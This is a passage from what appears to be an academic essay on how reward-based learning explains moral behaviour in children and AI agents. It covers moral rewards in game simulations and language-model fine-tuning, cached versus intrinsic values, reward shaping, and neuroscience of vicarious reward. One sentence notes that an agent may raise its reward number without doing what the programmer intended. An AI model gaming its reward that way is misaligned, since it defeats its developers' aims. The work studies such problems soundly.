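Whether a reward is sufficient to produce cooperation also depends on how much experience the learner has. The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma had 10,000 rounds with the same partner, and those in the Ultimatum Game had up to 100 million. Children get far less practice at sharing treats. A reward that produces cooperation after 10,000 rounds might leave a child's behaviour almost unchanged after 50, unless she learns faster or already knows a lot about other people.

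Simulations are more informative when a reward fails to produce cooperation. Half of the pairs of Virtue-equality agents ended up defecting, which is a problem for the claim that people cooperate only because they dislike inequality. That claim would need to include another motive, such as a preference for larger payoffs.

Simulations can also identify situations where the rewards would lead to different behaviour. Suppose cooperating still costs 1 but gives the other player only 0.5. The Utilitarian agent would stop cooperating, because each act of cooperation would lower the total payoff by 0.5. The Virtue-kindness agent would continue, since it gets a reward of 5 for cooperating whether or not anyone benefits. The Deontological agent would still have to cooperate with any opponent that had just cooperated. Researchers could make the same change in an experiment with people. They could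 also raise the cost of behaving well and see when people stop, an approach that *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) applies to artificial agents.

Programmers supplied the moral rewards in these simulations, so the results provide no evidence of how a person might acquire such rewards. Wang and colleagues address that question with evolved reward networks, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose an internal model of praise to address it.

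### Moral rewards for language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of human writing. Developers then usually adjust them by having people compare their answers and rewarding the kinds people prefer, which leaves the values implicit in the comparisons. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead wrote the values down as reward formulas, one utilitarian and one deontological. They used these formulas to fine-tune a small model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, as it played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This further training made the model more likely to choose moves that earned higher rewards.

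The moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to several other two-player games.

The transfer to other games is important because cooperation in the original game can be ambiguous. One of the model's opponents played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the model's last move. Mutual cooperation gave the model a payoff of 3 per round. Defecting gave it 4 once, but only 1 in each later round if it kept defecting. A selfish player that looked ahead would therefore cooperate too.

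An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, question how much the transfer proves, since the new games resembled the old one and training was long. They tested generalisation across a wider range of situations, using 680 everyday moral dilemmas with two options each, chosen because people disagreed about them. They rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-4B both for choosing the option that a given moral theory favours and for reasoning as the theory prescribes. On dilemmas the model had not seen, its alignment score rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training and by 0.450 after deontological training.

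These numbers are hard to interpret, because An and Du rescale the scores for three moral theories to add up to 1, which can magnify small differences. If the raw scores were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the first would become 0.36 under one setting of the formula and 0.79 under another. An and Du also took the correct answers from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which they had instructed to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist would. The training therefore taught the model to generalise Claude's version of each theory.

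Learning to cooperate in a game doesn't necessarily improve moral judgement in general. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, applied similar rewards to larger models. In a 27-billion-parameter model, moral rewards made choices in ethical scenarios much more resistant to hostile instructions, but accuracy on a separate test of moral judgement fell from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent. Training on the game's payoffs alone left accuracy at 77.5 per cent, so playing the game probably didn't cause the drop. The moral reward may have taught the model a narrow rule, which it then applied in cases the rule didn't fit.

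Language models can also learn moral behaviour from examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on answers calculated from a formula for a selfish or a moral player. A fairly small set of examples produced clearly different behaviour, though the models' choices did not always match their stated beliefs. The formula for moral preferences was used only to generate examples, never to reward the model, so this case raises a difficulty similar to that of telling a conformity reward from copying.

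All these experiments are also limited as evidence about children because a language model has read many human discussions of fairness and kindness before it receives its first moral reward. The reward may only make it use what it already knows. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) mentions a suggestion that fine-tuning merely puts a wrapper around a largely unchanged model. It also cites Railton's argument that a machine's ethics would be more robust if they developed together with its other abilities from the start. A child's moral learning is closer to what Railton describes, so fine-tuning may be more comparable to an adult taking a job with a strict code of conduct.

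### Rules, rewards and dispositions

Programmers can also write moral rules directly into a machine, or let it infer people's preferences without giving it any principle. Tennant and colleagues recommend moral rewards as a compromise in which the programmer states a principle and the machine learns how to apply it. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) criticizes both rules and rewards. Programmers write rules in advance, so the rules often fail in ambiguous or changing situations. Obeying them also doesn't build lasting habits. A single reward combines many moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them, and the agent may find a way to raise the number without doing what the programmer intended.

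The Virtue-mixed agent supports the complaint about hidden trade-offs, because its formula appears to treat equality and kindness alike but kindness determined its behaviour. *MoralityGym* gives the complaint less support. Rosen and colleagues also trained two agents that kept the moral cost separate from the task reward and tried to hold it below a limit. Both did worse than the agent with a single combined reward in all 14 comparisons, and one scored below the random robot in 13. But the researchers had already ranked the norms, whereas Ghasemi and Crowley are more concerned with cases in which nobody knows how much one value should count against another.

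As an alternative, Ghasemi and Crowley propose that agents should acquire virtues, meaning stable dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. Agents could begin by learning from imperfect examples of good behaviour. They would keep separate rewards for separate values, as the agents of Zhang and colleagues did. Ghasemi and Crowley also want researchers to draw on a wider range of ethical traditions, including Confucian, Daoist and Persian ideas. They would test a virtue by changing an agent's partners or reversing its incentives to see whether the behaviour persists.

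One of their proposals has an exact form. The agent starts with a template of virtuous behaviour and maximises

J = E[R] − λL

E[R] is the agent's expected reward, L is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's, and λ is the weight on staying close to the template.

Suppose the child's template is to share her treat 90 per cent of the time. If she shares with probability p, her expected reward is 3 − p and L is (p − 0.9)². Her best choice is then p = 0.9 − 1/(2λ), if this is not negative. She shares 40 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and 80 per cent with λ = 5. A fixed bonus for sharing would instead make a reward-maximising child share always or never.

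The disposition to share is fairly stable, though temptation can weaken it. If keeping the treat became worth 5 instead of 3, a child with λ = 5 would still share 60 per cent of the time. Ghasemi and Crowley offer a plan for research and report no experiments of their own, but they describe earlier work in which researchers tried this method on a single agent in a simple role-playing game. The agent chose the honest action more often as λ increased.

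Their alternative may also be closer to a moral reward than it seems. The penalty λL is subtracted from the expected reward, so the child is still maximising one number, and somebody has to choose λ and the template. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any such method can avoid turning moral guidance back into a single reward. They suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning.

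## Telling an intrinsic reward from an instrumental one

A person's reward function, unlike a program's, is hidden, and her feelings are a poor guide to it. If a girl recoils from pushing another child, regardless of the consequences, her reward function may contain a penalty for pushing, or pushing may have a low cached value because it has often ended in tears and a scolding. Either would make pushing seem wrong in itself.

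### How an act can feel wrong because of its past

Cushman's 2013 theory uses cached values to explain why people judge two versions of the trolley problem differently. Most people think it is acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley from five people onto a track with one. Few think it is acceptable to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, though this also kills one person and saves five. A model-based learner who cares about lives would act in both cases. A model-free learner relies on what has followed similar actions before, and pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, while flipping switches has not.

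Suppose a girl receives a total reward of −2 from the crying and scolding that follow each time she pushes someone. With a learning rate of 0.2, the cached value of pushing falls to −0.4 after one push, −1.34 after five and −1.79 after ten. The value is still −1.79 when she stands on the footbridge years later, because it contains no information about trolleys. It conflicts with her calculation of the lives at stake, which is why the footbridge feels like a dilemma and the switch much less so.

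Cushman describes such values as intrinsic to the action because the learner doesn't represent what the action leads to. But a cached value is not an intrinsic reward. The −1.79 is an estimate of the tears and scolding that usually follow a push, and it would rise towards 0 if she pushed people repeatedly and nothing bad happened. An intrinsic penalty is part of the reward function, so she would receive it with every push, whatever followed. A model-based learner could have such a penalty too, since a reward function can attach numbers to actions as well as outcomes.

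In an experiment that Cushman and colleagues published in 2012, participants carried out pretend attacks, such as hitting a baby doll against a table and firing a fake gun at an experimenter. They knew they were hurting nobody, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion. This happened more when they carried out the attacks than when they watched them, so they were probably not just imagining an injury. The experiment is good evidence that people value actions as well as outcomes. It doesn't show that the value is cached, because an intrinsic penalty for violent actions would have the same effect.

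The theory also covers acts a person has never performed. Most people have never shot anyone, but they may acquire a cached value for shooting from films and warnings. Cushman extends the idea to goals. If pursuing the goal of harming someone has usually turned out badly, the goal acquires a low value. On the footbridge, harming the man is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is only a side effect of diverting it. This would explain why people judge harm more severely when somebody uses it as a means.

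The shock experiment by Lockwood and colleagues fits the theory, because participants' choices were more model-free when a stranger would receive the shocks. But the experiment didn't measure what participants thought was wrong.

### Aversion without condemnation

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, doubts that a low cached value is enough to make people condemn an act. She imagines Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam expected a pleasant morning, so the prediction error is very large, and he may never go to a café again. Yet he would hardly be morally suspicious of other people in cafés, or feel guilty if he went back. The participants who hit the doll presumably didn't think they had done anything wrong either.

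Ayars suggests that people condemn an act when they recognise that it breaks a rule, perhaps only if they also feel an aversion to it. Cached values could then be part of the explanation, but the cached-value theory would lose much of its appeal, because it was meant to explain moral judgment by ordinary learning, without stored moral rules. Her suggestion also does not settle whether the aversion is a cached value or an intrinsic penalty.

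One study found that people who would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a fake knife were also more likely to condemn harmful acts in moral dilemmas. Cushman takes this as a sign that aversion leads to condemnation. Ayars replies that a strong commitment to rules against violence could cause both.

She also objects that if condemnation comes from past punishment, people with different pasts should judge differently. Yet about 90 per cent of people, from different cultures and levels of education, condemn pushing the man, and children do so from the age of three. Boys fight more than girls and see more violence on screen, so they might be expected to have learned a stronger aversion. But in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices.

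The update rule weakens this objection. If every push brings −2, twenty pushes reduce the value of pushing to −1.98, and another twenty reduce it by only about 0.02 more. A boy who has pushed forty children will therefore feel about the same about pushing as a girl who has pushed twenty. Once both have had enough experience, only the usual result of a push matters. Ayars anticipates the reply that a small amount of experience is enough, and asks for evidence of it. Ten pushes would already bring the value to nine tenths of its final level, and many toddlers push that often in a week. The reply doesn't work if the usual result differs, as it should between a child whose parents punish every push and one whose parents ignore them.

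Cushman also predicted that people would judge typical ways of hurting someone more harshly than unusual ones. But people are as likely to condemn pushing the man with a long pole as pushing him by hand. This counts against the theory only if people learn separate values for pushing with a pole and pushing by hand. If they cache a single value for pushing in general, the theory predicts that the pole will make no difference.

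Ayars's criticism of the account of means and side effects is harder to answer. Suppose a child reaches for a toy at the back of a shelf, knowing that she will knock the others down and break them. Her parents will scold her even though breaking them wasn't her aim. Foreseen harm therefore has a history of punishment too, and it isn't clear why harm as a goal should have a much worse one. Ayars doesn't regard any of these criticisms as decisive, and she allows that cached values may contribute to moral judgment.

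### Whether trained intuitions deserve trust

Railton has argued that moral intuitions deserve more credit than psychologists often give them, because they can draw on a lifetime of learning. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, replies that learning produces good intuitions only if the learner's experience resembles the cases she will later judge and the feedback reflects values she would endorse.

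The footbridge case fails the condition about experience, because violence against innocent people nearly always does harm and the example stipulates that this time it does good. In Greene's view, an intuition trained on ordinary violence is right about ordinary violence but unreliable in this case. The condition about feedback fails in disputes between groups, such as those over abortion or same-sex marriage, where people learn their views from neighbours who reward agreement. Greene thinks moral intuitions work fairly well within a group, where most people want the same things from one another.

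Greene illustrates the danger with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, a rat that has just eaten its fill will go back to pressing, although it no longer wants the food. If it could talk, he says, it might claim to press from a sense of duty. Another rat might say that pressing is what a rat of good character does. A third might feel the same urge, notice that pressing does nobody any good, and stop. Greene suspects that philosophers who reject utilitarianism because of the footbridge dilemma are like the first two rats, who find noble reasons for pressing.

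This argument depends on the aversion being a cached value. Suppose instead that a woman's reward function contains a large penalty for violence. She knows how the footbridge differs from a playground, expects pushing to save four more lives than it takes, and still judges pushing to be worse. She isn't mistaken about the consequences, so pointing out that her experience was unrepresentative won't change her mind.

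Greene could still criticise the penalty itself. He describes a rat whose favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison, so that its reward signal is positive for something very bad. Someone might similarly criticise a reward function that penalises violence even when violence saves lives. But that criticism needs a moral argument about what people should find rewarding, which facts about learning alone cannot provide. Whether Greene's argument applies to a given person therefore depends on whether she has a cached value or an intrinsic penalty, either of which would make her refuse to push.

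### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Different reward functions might explain a person's choices equally well, even if a researcher could observe every choice the person made. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for an important family of cases in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, in which a programmer gives an artificial learner extra rewards to guide it towards a goal, and wanted to know which extra rewards leave its best course of action unchanged.

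Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, the programmer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, that was best before the addition is still best after it.

This is because the additions cancel. If a learner goes from state A to B to C, it receives an extra γΦ(B) − Φ(A) for the first step and γΦ(C) − Φ(B) for the second. The second addition comes a step later, so it is discounted by γ, and its −γΦ(B) cancels the γΦ(B) from the first. The same happens at every later step. Over a long enough life, or if the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(A) remains. The learner can't change where it started, so the additions give it no reason to prefer one route to another.

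Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve it. For example, if a father frowns when a girl snatches a toy but his praise when she gives it back outweighs the frown, she can learn to keep snatching and returning it. Additions based on potentials never give a net benefit for repeating such a cycle.

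The theorem applies to helping. Suppose again that a boy will give a child a reward worth 2 the day after she shares her treat. If she counts only her own payoffs, sharing is worth 2 immediately and 3.8 in total when γ is 0.9.

Suppose the state in which the boy owes her something has a potential of 2, and every other state has a potential of 0. Sharing moves her into that state, which adds 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 to her reward. Leaving it the next day adds 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. Sharing now gives her an immediate reward of 3.8, and the repayment gives her 2 − 2 = 0. She seems to find helping rewarding and to have no interest in being repaid, but by the theorem she should make the same choices as before.

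The table also includes a child who values helping for itself. She gets the same 1.8 for sharing, but what the boy does the next day makes no difference to her.

| Child | Reward for sharing | Next day, if he repays | Total | Next day, if he doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only her own payoffs | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Has the potential added | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | −2 | 2 |
| Values helping for itself | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

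Keeping the treat is worth 3 to each of the three children. While the boy repays them, all three share, so their behavior doesn't distinguish them. If he moves away and they know it, only the child who values helping for its own sake keeps sharing.

The child with the added potential always behaves like the child who values only her own payoffs. If the boy doesn't repay her, the loss of 2 the next day, discounted to 1.8, cancels her gain from helping. Her reward for sharing is an advance on the repayment. An experimenter who measured it when she shared, with a brain scan for instance, could easily mistake it for an intrinsic reward. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would also have to measure her reward when the boy didn't repay her.

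Watching children learn wouldn't distinguish all the possibilities either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared a learner that receives extra rewards based on potentials with one that receives no extra rewards but uses the potentials as its initial values. He proved that the same experiences change both learners' values by the same amounts. Under most standard rules for choosing actions, both learners also choose each action with the same probability.

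In the example, an inborn expectation that being owed something is worth 2 could replace the additions. The first time a child with this expectation shares, her prediction error is 2 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 3.8, because she already expects something good to follow. The next day, she receives the repayment of 2 she expected, so the error is 0. The child with the added potential also has errors of 3.8 and 0. Therefore, we cannot distinguish, from behaviour alone, between a reward for helping that later events cancel and optimism about what helping will bring.

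Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a learner's behaviour to its reward function. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits the behaviour, because it makes all ways of behaving equally good. A researcher can exclude this solution by assuming that people choose more rewarding options more often, since a child with no rewards would then choose at random. But this assumption doesn't come from the data, and it doesn't exclude the child with the added potential.

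*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sets out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of evidence unchanged. It extends the theorem of Ng and colleagues to every change that preserves the best policies in a given task. It also explains why combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce ambiguity about the reward. The table is a small example, because the boy's departure creates a new task in which the child who values helping for itself stands out.

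How much the ambiguity matters depends on the researcher's question. Any reward function that fits a child's behaviour is enough to predict whether she will share with the same boy tomorrow. But to predict what she will do after he moves away, or to decide whether she is kind, the researcher needs to know whether she finds sharing rewarding in itself or shares to get something else.

### Taking away the payoff

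Researchers can change the child's circumstances in several ways to find out why she shares. The table lists what they could conclude if she passed each test.

| Test | What she does to pass | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation | Shares at once, though she no longer wants the repayment | Planning for that repayment | A cached value, or some other payoff |
| Extinction | Keeps sharing after many unrepaid times | A cached value that adjusts quickly | Slow learning, or praise she supplies herself |
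| Anonymity | Shares when she believes nobody will know | Hope of praise and fear of blame | Cached values and imagined approval |
| Transfer to incidental cues | Comes to like a colour that accompanies sharing | Copying and mere habit | Whether the reward is intrinsic |
| Insensitivity to cost | Shares even when it costs her much more | A weak motive | A strong instrumental motive |

Suppose the boy always repays her in toffees, and she has just eaten so many that she doesn't want any more. If she shares in order to get toffees and plans ahead, the value of sharing drops from 3.8 to 2, and she keeps her treat. If she shares anyway, she isn't planning for toffees. But a cached value of 3.8 would also lead her to share, just as a rat that is full may keep pressing its lever.

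Behaviour is more likely to persist out of habit after long practice. Greene cites an experiment in which researchers made rats' food cause nausea. Rats with little training soon stopped eating it, while heavily trained rats were slower to change. Persistence after two or three repayments is therefore better evidence of an intrinsic reward than persistence after two hundred. Fornari and colleagues' participants changed their choices as soon as they heard that the money or the shocks would stop, but they had made only ten choices between the symbols, which left little time for a habit to form. People who have practised kindness for forty years might adjust much less.

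Social behaviour also brings more than one benefit. A child who shares with a boy may not want his toffees today, but she may still want his company or an invitation to his birthday. When a rat presses a lever for a single reward, a researcher can devalue that reward completely. With people, a researcher would have to find and remove every benefit that matters, or show that the remaining ones are too small to explain the sharing.

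An extinction test deals with cached values by letting the child learn that repayment has stopped. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 2 for each unrepaid share, the cached value of sharing falls from 3.8 to 3.44, then 3.15, then 2.92. If the value of keeping her treats has settled at 3, she starts keeping them after three unrepaid shares. For a child who values helping for itself, the value of sharing stays at 3.8. If the learning rate were 0.02, it would take thirty unrepaid shares to bring the cached value below 3, and an experimenter who stopped after twenty would wrongly conclude that the child values helping for itself. A child with Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal model of a caregiver's praise would keep sharing however long the test lasted, because the model goes on supplying the reward.

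Extinction tests work badly for prohibitions. A person who thinks it wrong to push people doesn't push them, so she never experiences a push that goes unpunished, and her cached value of −1.79 doesn't change. Sam may likewise avoid cafés for life without finding out that they are safe. Anthropologists have observed that people obey their group's moral rules for decades without threats, but for this reason the observation is weaker evidence of intrinsic reward when a rule forbids an action than when it requires one. To test a prohibition properly, researchers would have to get people to break it repeatedly, which would be unethical for serious rules. They might use pretend violence instead. An aversion to hitting a doll should fade over hundreds of harmless blows if it is a cached value, but not if it is an intrinsic penalty.

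Anonymity removes the incentives of repayment, reputation and punishment, as long as the person believes in it. It doesn't directly change the values she cached while other people were usually watching, so a single generous choice in a laboratory may be a habit from outside. She can also still imagine what her father would think. But if people stayed generous through many private choices, neither present incentives nor a quickly changing cached value could explain it.

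### Looking for reward in the surroundings

Persistence can show that something sustains a behaviour, but not that it is a reward. Mauter and Liljeholm addressed this by using coloured shapes to test whether the appeal of agreement spread to a colour that regularly accompanied it, and they found no sign that it did. Researchers could study helping in the same way. If a blue light comes on whenever a child shares, and sharing is rewarding, she should come to like blue. If she shares only because she has seen others do it, or out of an old habit that is no longer rewarded, the light accompanies no additional reward and should not make her like blue more.

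A positive result wouldn't show that the reward is intrinsic. In Mauter and Liljeholm's first study, the colours that went with winning became more appealing, although the prize was money, which people want mostly for what it buys. A child who expects repayment would come to like the blue light too, because it regularly comes before a toffee. The transfer test therefore has to come after other payoffs have been removed. If the light first appeared after repayment had stopped, and the child still came to like it, repayment could hardly be the reason.

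The strength of a negative result depends on how well the method detects rewards of the expected size. Researchers can check this by including a small payment of known value and seeing whether the colour paired with it becomes more appealing. If a few pence have an effect and helping has none, any reward for helping is probably worth less than that.

### Raising the cost of helping

People tend to think worse of someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date than of someone who doesn't volunteer at all. *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, by Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, uses this example to introduce a test of motive for people and artificial agents. If the volunteer leaves when the date moves to another shift, the motive was probably not the charity. A volunteer who stays, even as the shifts get longer, seems to have a better motive. But some people carry on with whatever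 they are doing, so the researchers would also check that the volunteer gives up morally neutral activities when these become too demanding.

They tried part of this test on artificial agents in a simulated orchard. They modelled the design on experiments in which toddlers could leave a toy to fetch something for an adult. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat all of it. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails 70 per cent of the time when it picks from shrubs.

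The tall agent can't tell yellow fruit from red, so the short agent has to signal which fruit it needs by trying to pick it. Mao and colleagues counted an act of help each time the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

A desert was added between the yellow fruit at the top of the orchard and the red fruit at the bottom so that the tall agent would lose more meals by helping. The agent finds nothing to eat while it crosses, so it loses more meals when the desert is wider.

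The tall agent's reward was

r′ = r − β·max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

where r is its reward for eating, and R_tall and R_short are running totals of what each agent has recently eaten, in which older meals gradually count for less. This is Fehr and Schmidt's penalty for being ahead, with β as its size. The short agent's reward came only from its own food.

Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in orchards with deserts of up to 15 units. They then tested the agents with deserts of up to 20 units. The agents' networks were fixed during the tests, but each agent had a memory that let it adjust to its orchard.

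As the desert widened, the agent with β at 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β at 0.5, and the agent with β at 0.25 stopped helping altogether. A stronger penalty for being ahead therefore made helping less sensitive to the desert's width, including at widths beyond any in training.

Mao and colleagues did not conclude that one agent was more moral than another, because they had not yet tested a morally neutral behaviour. They suspected that the agents trained with a larger β would act in much the same way if the short agent were absent. In that case, the agents' persistence might be inflexibility that this training happened to produce.

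The comparison is also limited because all three agents had the same kind of reward in different strengths, and none of them helped in order to get something back. The experiment shows that insensitivity to cost can reveal how strong a reward is, but not that it can separate intrinsic from instrumental rewards. There is reason to doubt that it can do so alone. Psychologists have long measured how much rats want food by raising the number of lever presses each portion requires, for example from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, until the animal gives up, and a hungry rat may persist for a long time without any moral motive.

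A selfish child can likewise be willing to give up more to share than a kind one. If a child has a welfare weight of 0.6 and expects no repayment, sharing is worth 2 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 to her and keeping is worth 3, so she will stop sharing if she has to give up more than a further 0.2. A child with a welfare weight of 0 who expects the boy to repay her values sharing at 3.8, so she will give up as much as a further 0.8. If sharing means giving up a further 0.5, only the selfish child shares.

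Researchers could avoid this mistake by measuring the most a child will give up to share, with and without repayment. A child who has a welfare weight of 0.6 and also expects repayment values sharing at 2 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 5, so she will give up as much as 2 more to share. Without repayment, she will give up only 0.2 more. The drop of 1.8 is the instrumental part of her motive. The rest could include a cached value as well as an intrinsic reward, so researchers would need to let her get used to sharing without repayment before measuring it.

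### When a means outlives its end

Even with perfect tests, researchers would disagree about some cases. A child first shares because adults praise her, and years later she shares when praise is impossible. A simpler example is the rats that pressed a lever for a visual cue after the sugar water paired with it had lost all appeal. In both cases, something first valued for what it brought is still valued when that result is absent or no longer wanted.

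One can call such a reward intrinsic because it no longer depends on anything else. By hypothesis, the child would still find sharing rewarding if it led to nothing further. On this view, how she came to value sharing doesn't matter. If an instrumental origin disqualified a reward, hardly any reward would be intrinsic, since natural selection made even food rewarding because eating helped animals survive and reproduce. Adults can love music just as much for its own sake even if their parents once bribed them to practise.

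The opposing view is that she has failed to update an estimate. Greene's rat at the lever doesn't value pressing as an end. Its cached value is an outdated forecast of food that it no longer wants. The same could be true of a child who keeps sharing out of habit. If she stops after three unrepaid shares, it seems odd to say that she valued sharing for its own sake on Monday and Tuesday but no longer did by Thursday. Greene's third rat adds another reason for doubt, since it still feels the urge to press but stops pressing once it understands where the urge came from. Someone who would abandon a motive after learning its origin doesn't seem to have held it as an end.

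The two views disagree less if we look at what the surviving number does in the learning equation. Prediction errors correct a cached value, whereas a reward produces prediction errors and so changes other values. If the child only repeats the ways of sharing that adults once praised, and does so less and less, a cached value is enough to explain her behaviour. If she learns new ways of helping that nobody praised, because helping itself reinforces them, then helping works as a reward for her, whatever its history. Behaviour can survive a devaluation test in either case. The rats' cue strengthened lever pressing, so it worked as a reward, though perhaps only temporarily, since conditioned reinforcers usually fade.

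Some learned rewards can be seen as either intrinsic or instrumental. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model, a child's prediction of her father's praise works as a reward while he is away, because it can teach her new behaviour and nothing corrects it. When he is present, it works as an estimate of his praise, because his reactions, or his silence, correct it. People who look only at what the reward currently depends on could call it intrinsic while he is away, but those who regard it as an estimate would say that it was always about his praise, and that his absence only kept her from finding out that he had stopped giving it.

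## Whether rewards for moral conduct are ordinary or selfish rewards

Suppose a girl passes every test, and researchers conclude that she finds another child's enjoyment rewarding for its own sake. One could still doubt that this makes her moral. The other child's enjoyment affects her learning in the same way as chocolate does, so it may be an ordinary reward with an unusual cause. The reward is also hers, so she may be just as selfish as a child who keeps every treat, and differ only in her tastes.

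### One scale for money and fairness

The formula r = r_self + w·r_other adds another child's gain to the learner's own, as if both were measured in the same unit. Many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* describes evidence for a "common neural currency". The same regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, respond to money, food, pain and social approval, and their activity varies with the size of the outcome. A common currency would help to explain how people choose between different kinds of reward, such as chocolate and a friend's approval.

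Giving to charity seems to involve the same scale. In *Value Computations in Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Charitable Decision Making*, Hare, Camerer and colleagues (2010) scanned people while they made donations and found that activity in the ventral medial prefrontal cortex rose with how much the donor valued the donation.

In *Equitable decision making is associated with neural markers of intrinsic value*, Zaki and Mitchell (2011) found that fair choices engaged brain regions that compute subjective value, even when they meant giving up money. Unfair choices engaged the anterior insula, which researchers link to unpleasant outcomes, and the strength of this response predicted how unwilling people were to choose unfairly. They concluded that prosocial behaviour represents "an intrinsic, and intrinsically social, class of reward", whereas standard economic models explain sharing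 as a covert attempt to avoid other people's disapproval.

The scans are better evidence that moral conduct is rewarding than that the reward is intrinsic. A person who expected praise for a fair choice would also value that choice highly, and the same brain regions respond to praise. People also tend to choose what they value more, whatever their reason, so activity that tracks value should accompany most free choices.

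A later experiment makes it harder to say what the reward is for. In *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014) had participants choose between an equal split of money and an unequal one that favoured either themselves or another person. When participants chose the unequal split, activity rose in the anterior insula, whoever gained. If the split favoured the other person, activity also rose in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. So the regions that responded to fairness in the 2011 experiment also respond when people give up fairness to be generous. A welfare weight, a warm glow or an expectation of thanks could each produce this result.

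### Watching someone else win

In *Common and distinct neural correlates of personal and vicarious reward*, Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki (2015) compared 25 brain-imaging studies of vicarious reward (575 participants) with 42 studies of people who received rewards themselves (805 participants). In the vicarious reward studies, people saw or imagined somebody else receiving something good, such as money, praise, a pleasant touch or a marriage proposal. Morelli and colleagues took the points of peak activity from each study, blurred each point to allow for uncertainty about its position, and looked for places where the studies agreed more than they would by chance.

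| Region | What researchers associate it with | Own reward | Another person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | The value of outcomes | Active | Active |
| Amygdala | Emotional importance | Active | Active |
| Nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum | Excitement and prediction errors | Active | Not consistently active |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and posterior superior temporal sulcus | Working out what others think and feel | Not consistently active | Active |

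Morelli and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may compute value regardless of who benefits. The regions in the last row may help the observer judge whether an outcome is good for the other person. Someone who loves ice cream can simply enjoy her own, but she needs to know whether a stranger likes it to be pleased that the stranger has won some.

The difference in the nucleus accumbens has several possible explanations. People often earn their own rewards by doing something, whereas most participants in the studies of vicarious reward only watched, which may also be less exciting. Three studies found activity in the nucleus accumbens when the winner was close to the participant, and *I am happy for us*, a study of winning money for parents and strangers, also emphasizes closeness.

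This difference could affect learning. If the nucleus accumbens carries the prediction errors that train behaviour, an observer might register a stranger's win as valuable and still learn little from it. That would fit with what Lockwood, Apps and colleagues found, which is that people learn more slowly when the rewards go to others. But Morelli and colleagues had too few studies to examine prediction errors separately, so this remains a guess.

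### Why shared activity may not be a shared signal

The caution that Levorsen and colleagues' results suggest about conformity and money also applies to vicarious reward. A single measuring point in a brain scan covers hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, so some could respond only to a person's own winnings while neighboring cells respond only to a stranger's. A meta-analysis is even less precise, because it combines average positions from different people and laboratories.

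Whether researchers find shared or specialised brain regions can also depend on how they analyse the data. As Lockwood explains, most studies comparing a person's own pain with someone else's look for regions that respond to both. Studies of other people's rewards have more often looked for regions that respond to another's reward but not to the person's own. Both searches would succeed in a brain with some shared regions and some specialised ones.

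Behaviour is better evidence of a common scale. Participants in the experiment by Yu and colleagues put a price on a stranger's electric shock, and anyone who trades money against pain must compare the two somehow, whether in one brain region or in several. But two things can be compared without being alike, as when a shop prices medicine and chewing gum in the same currency.

### Duties without a price

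Some people believe that no reward could justify breaking certain duties. Suppose a girl has promised to guard a boy's treat while he is away, and breaking the promise brings a penalty W. If W is 10, she won't break it for a treat worth 3, but she will for a prize worth 11. Raising W to 100 only means that the prize must be worth more than 100.

With an infinite penalty, no finite reward could outweigh breaking a promise, but the penalty would also stop the learning rule from working. After one broken promise, the value of promise-breaking would be minus infinity, and no later experience could change it. Breaking ten promises would also be no worse than breaking one.

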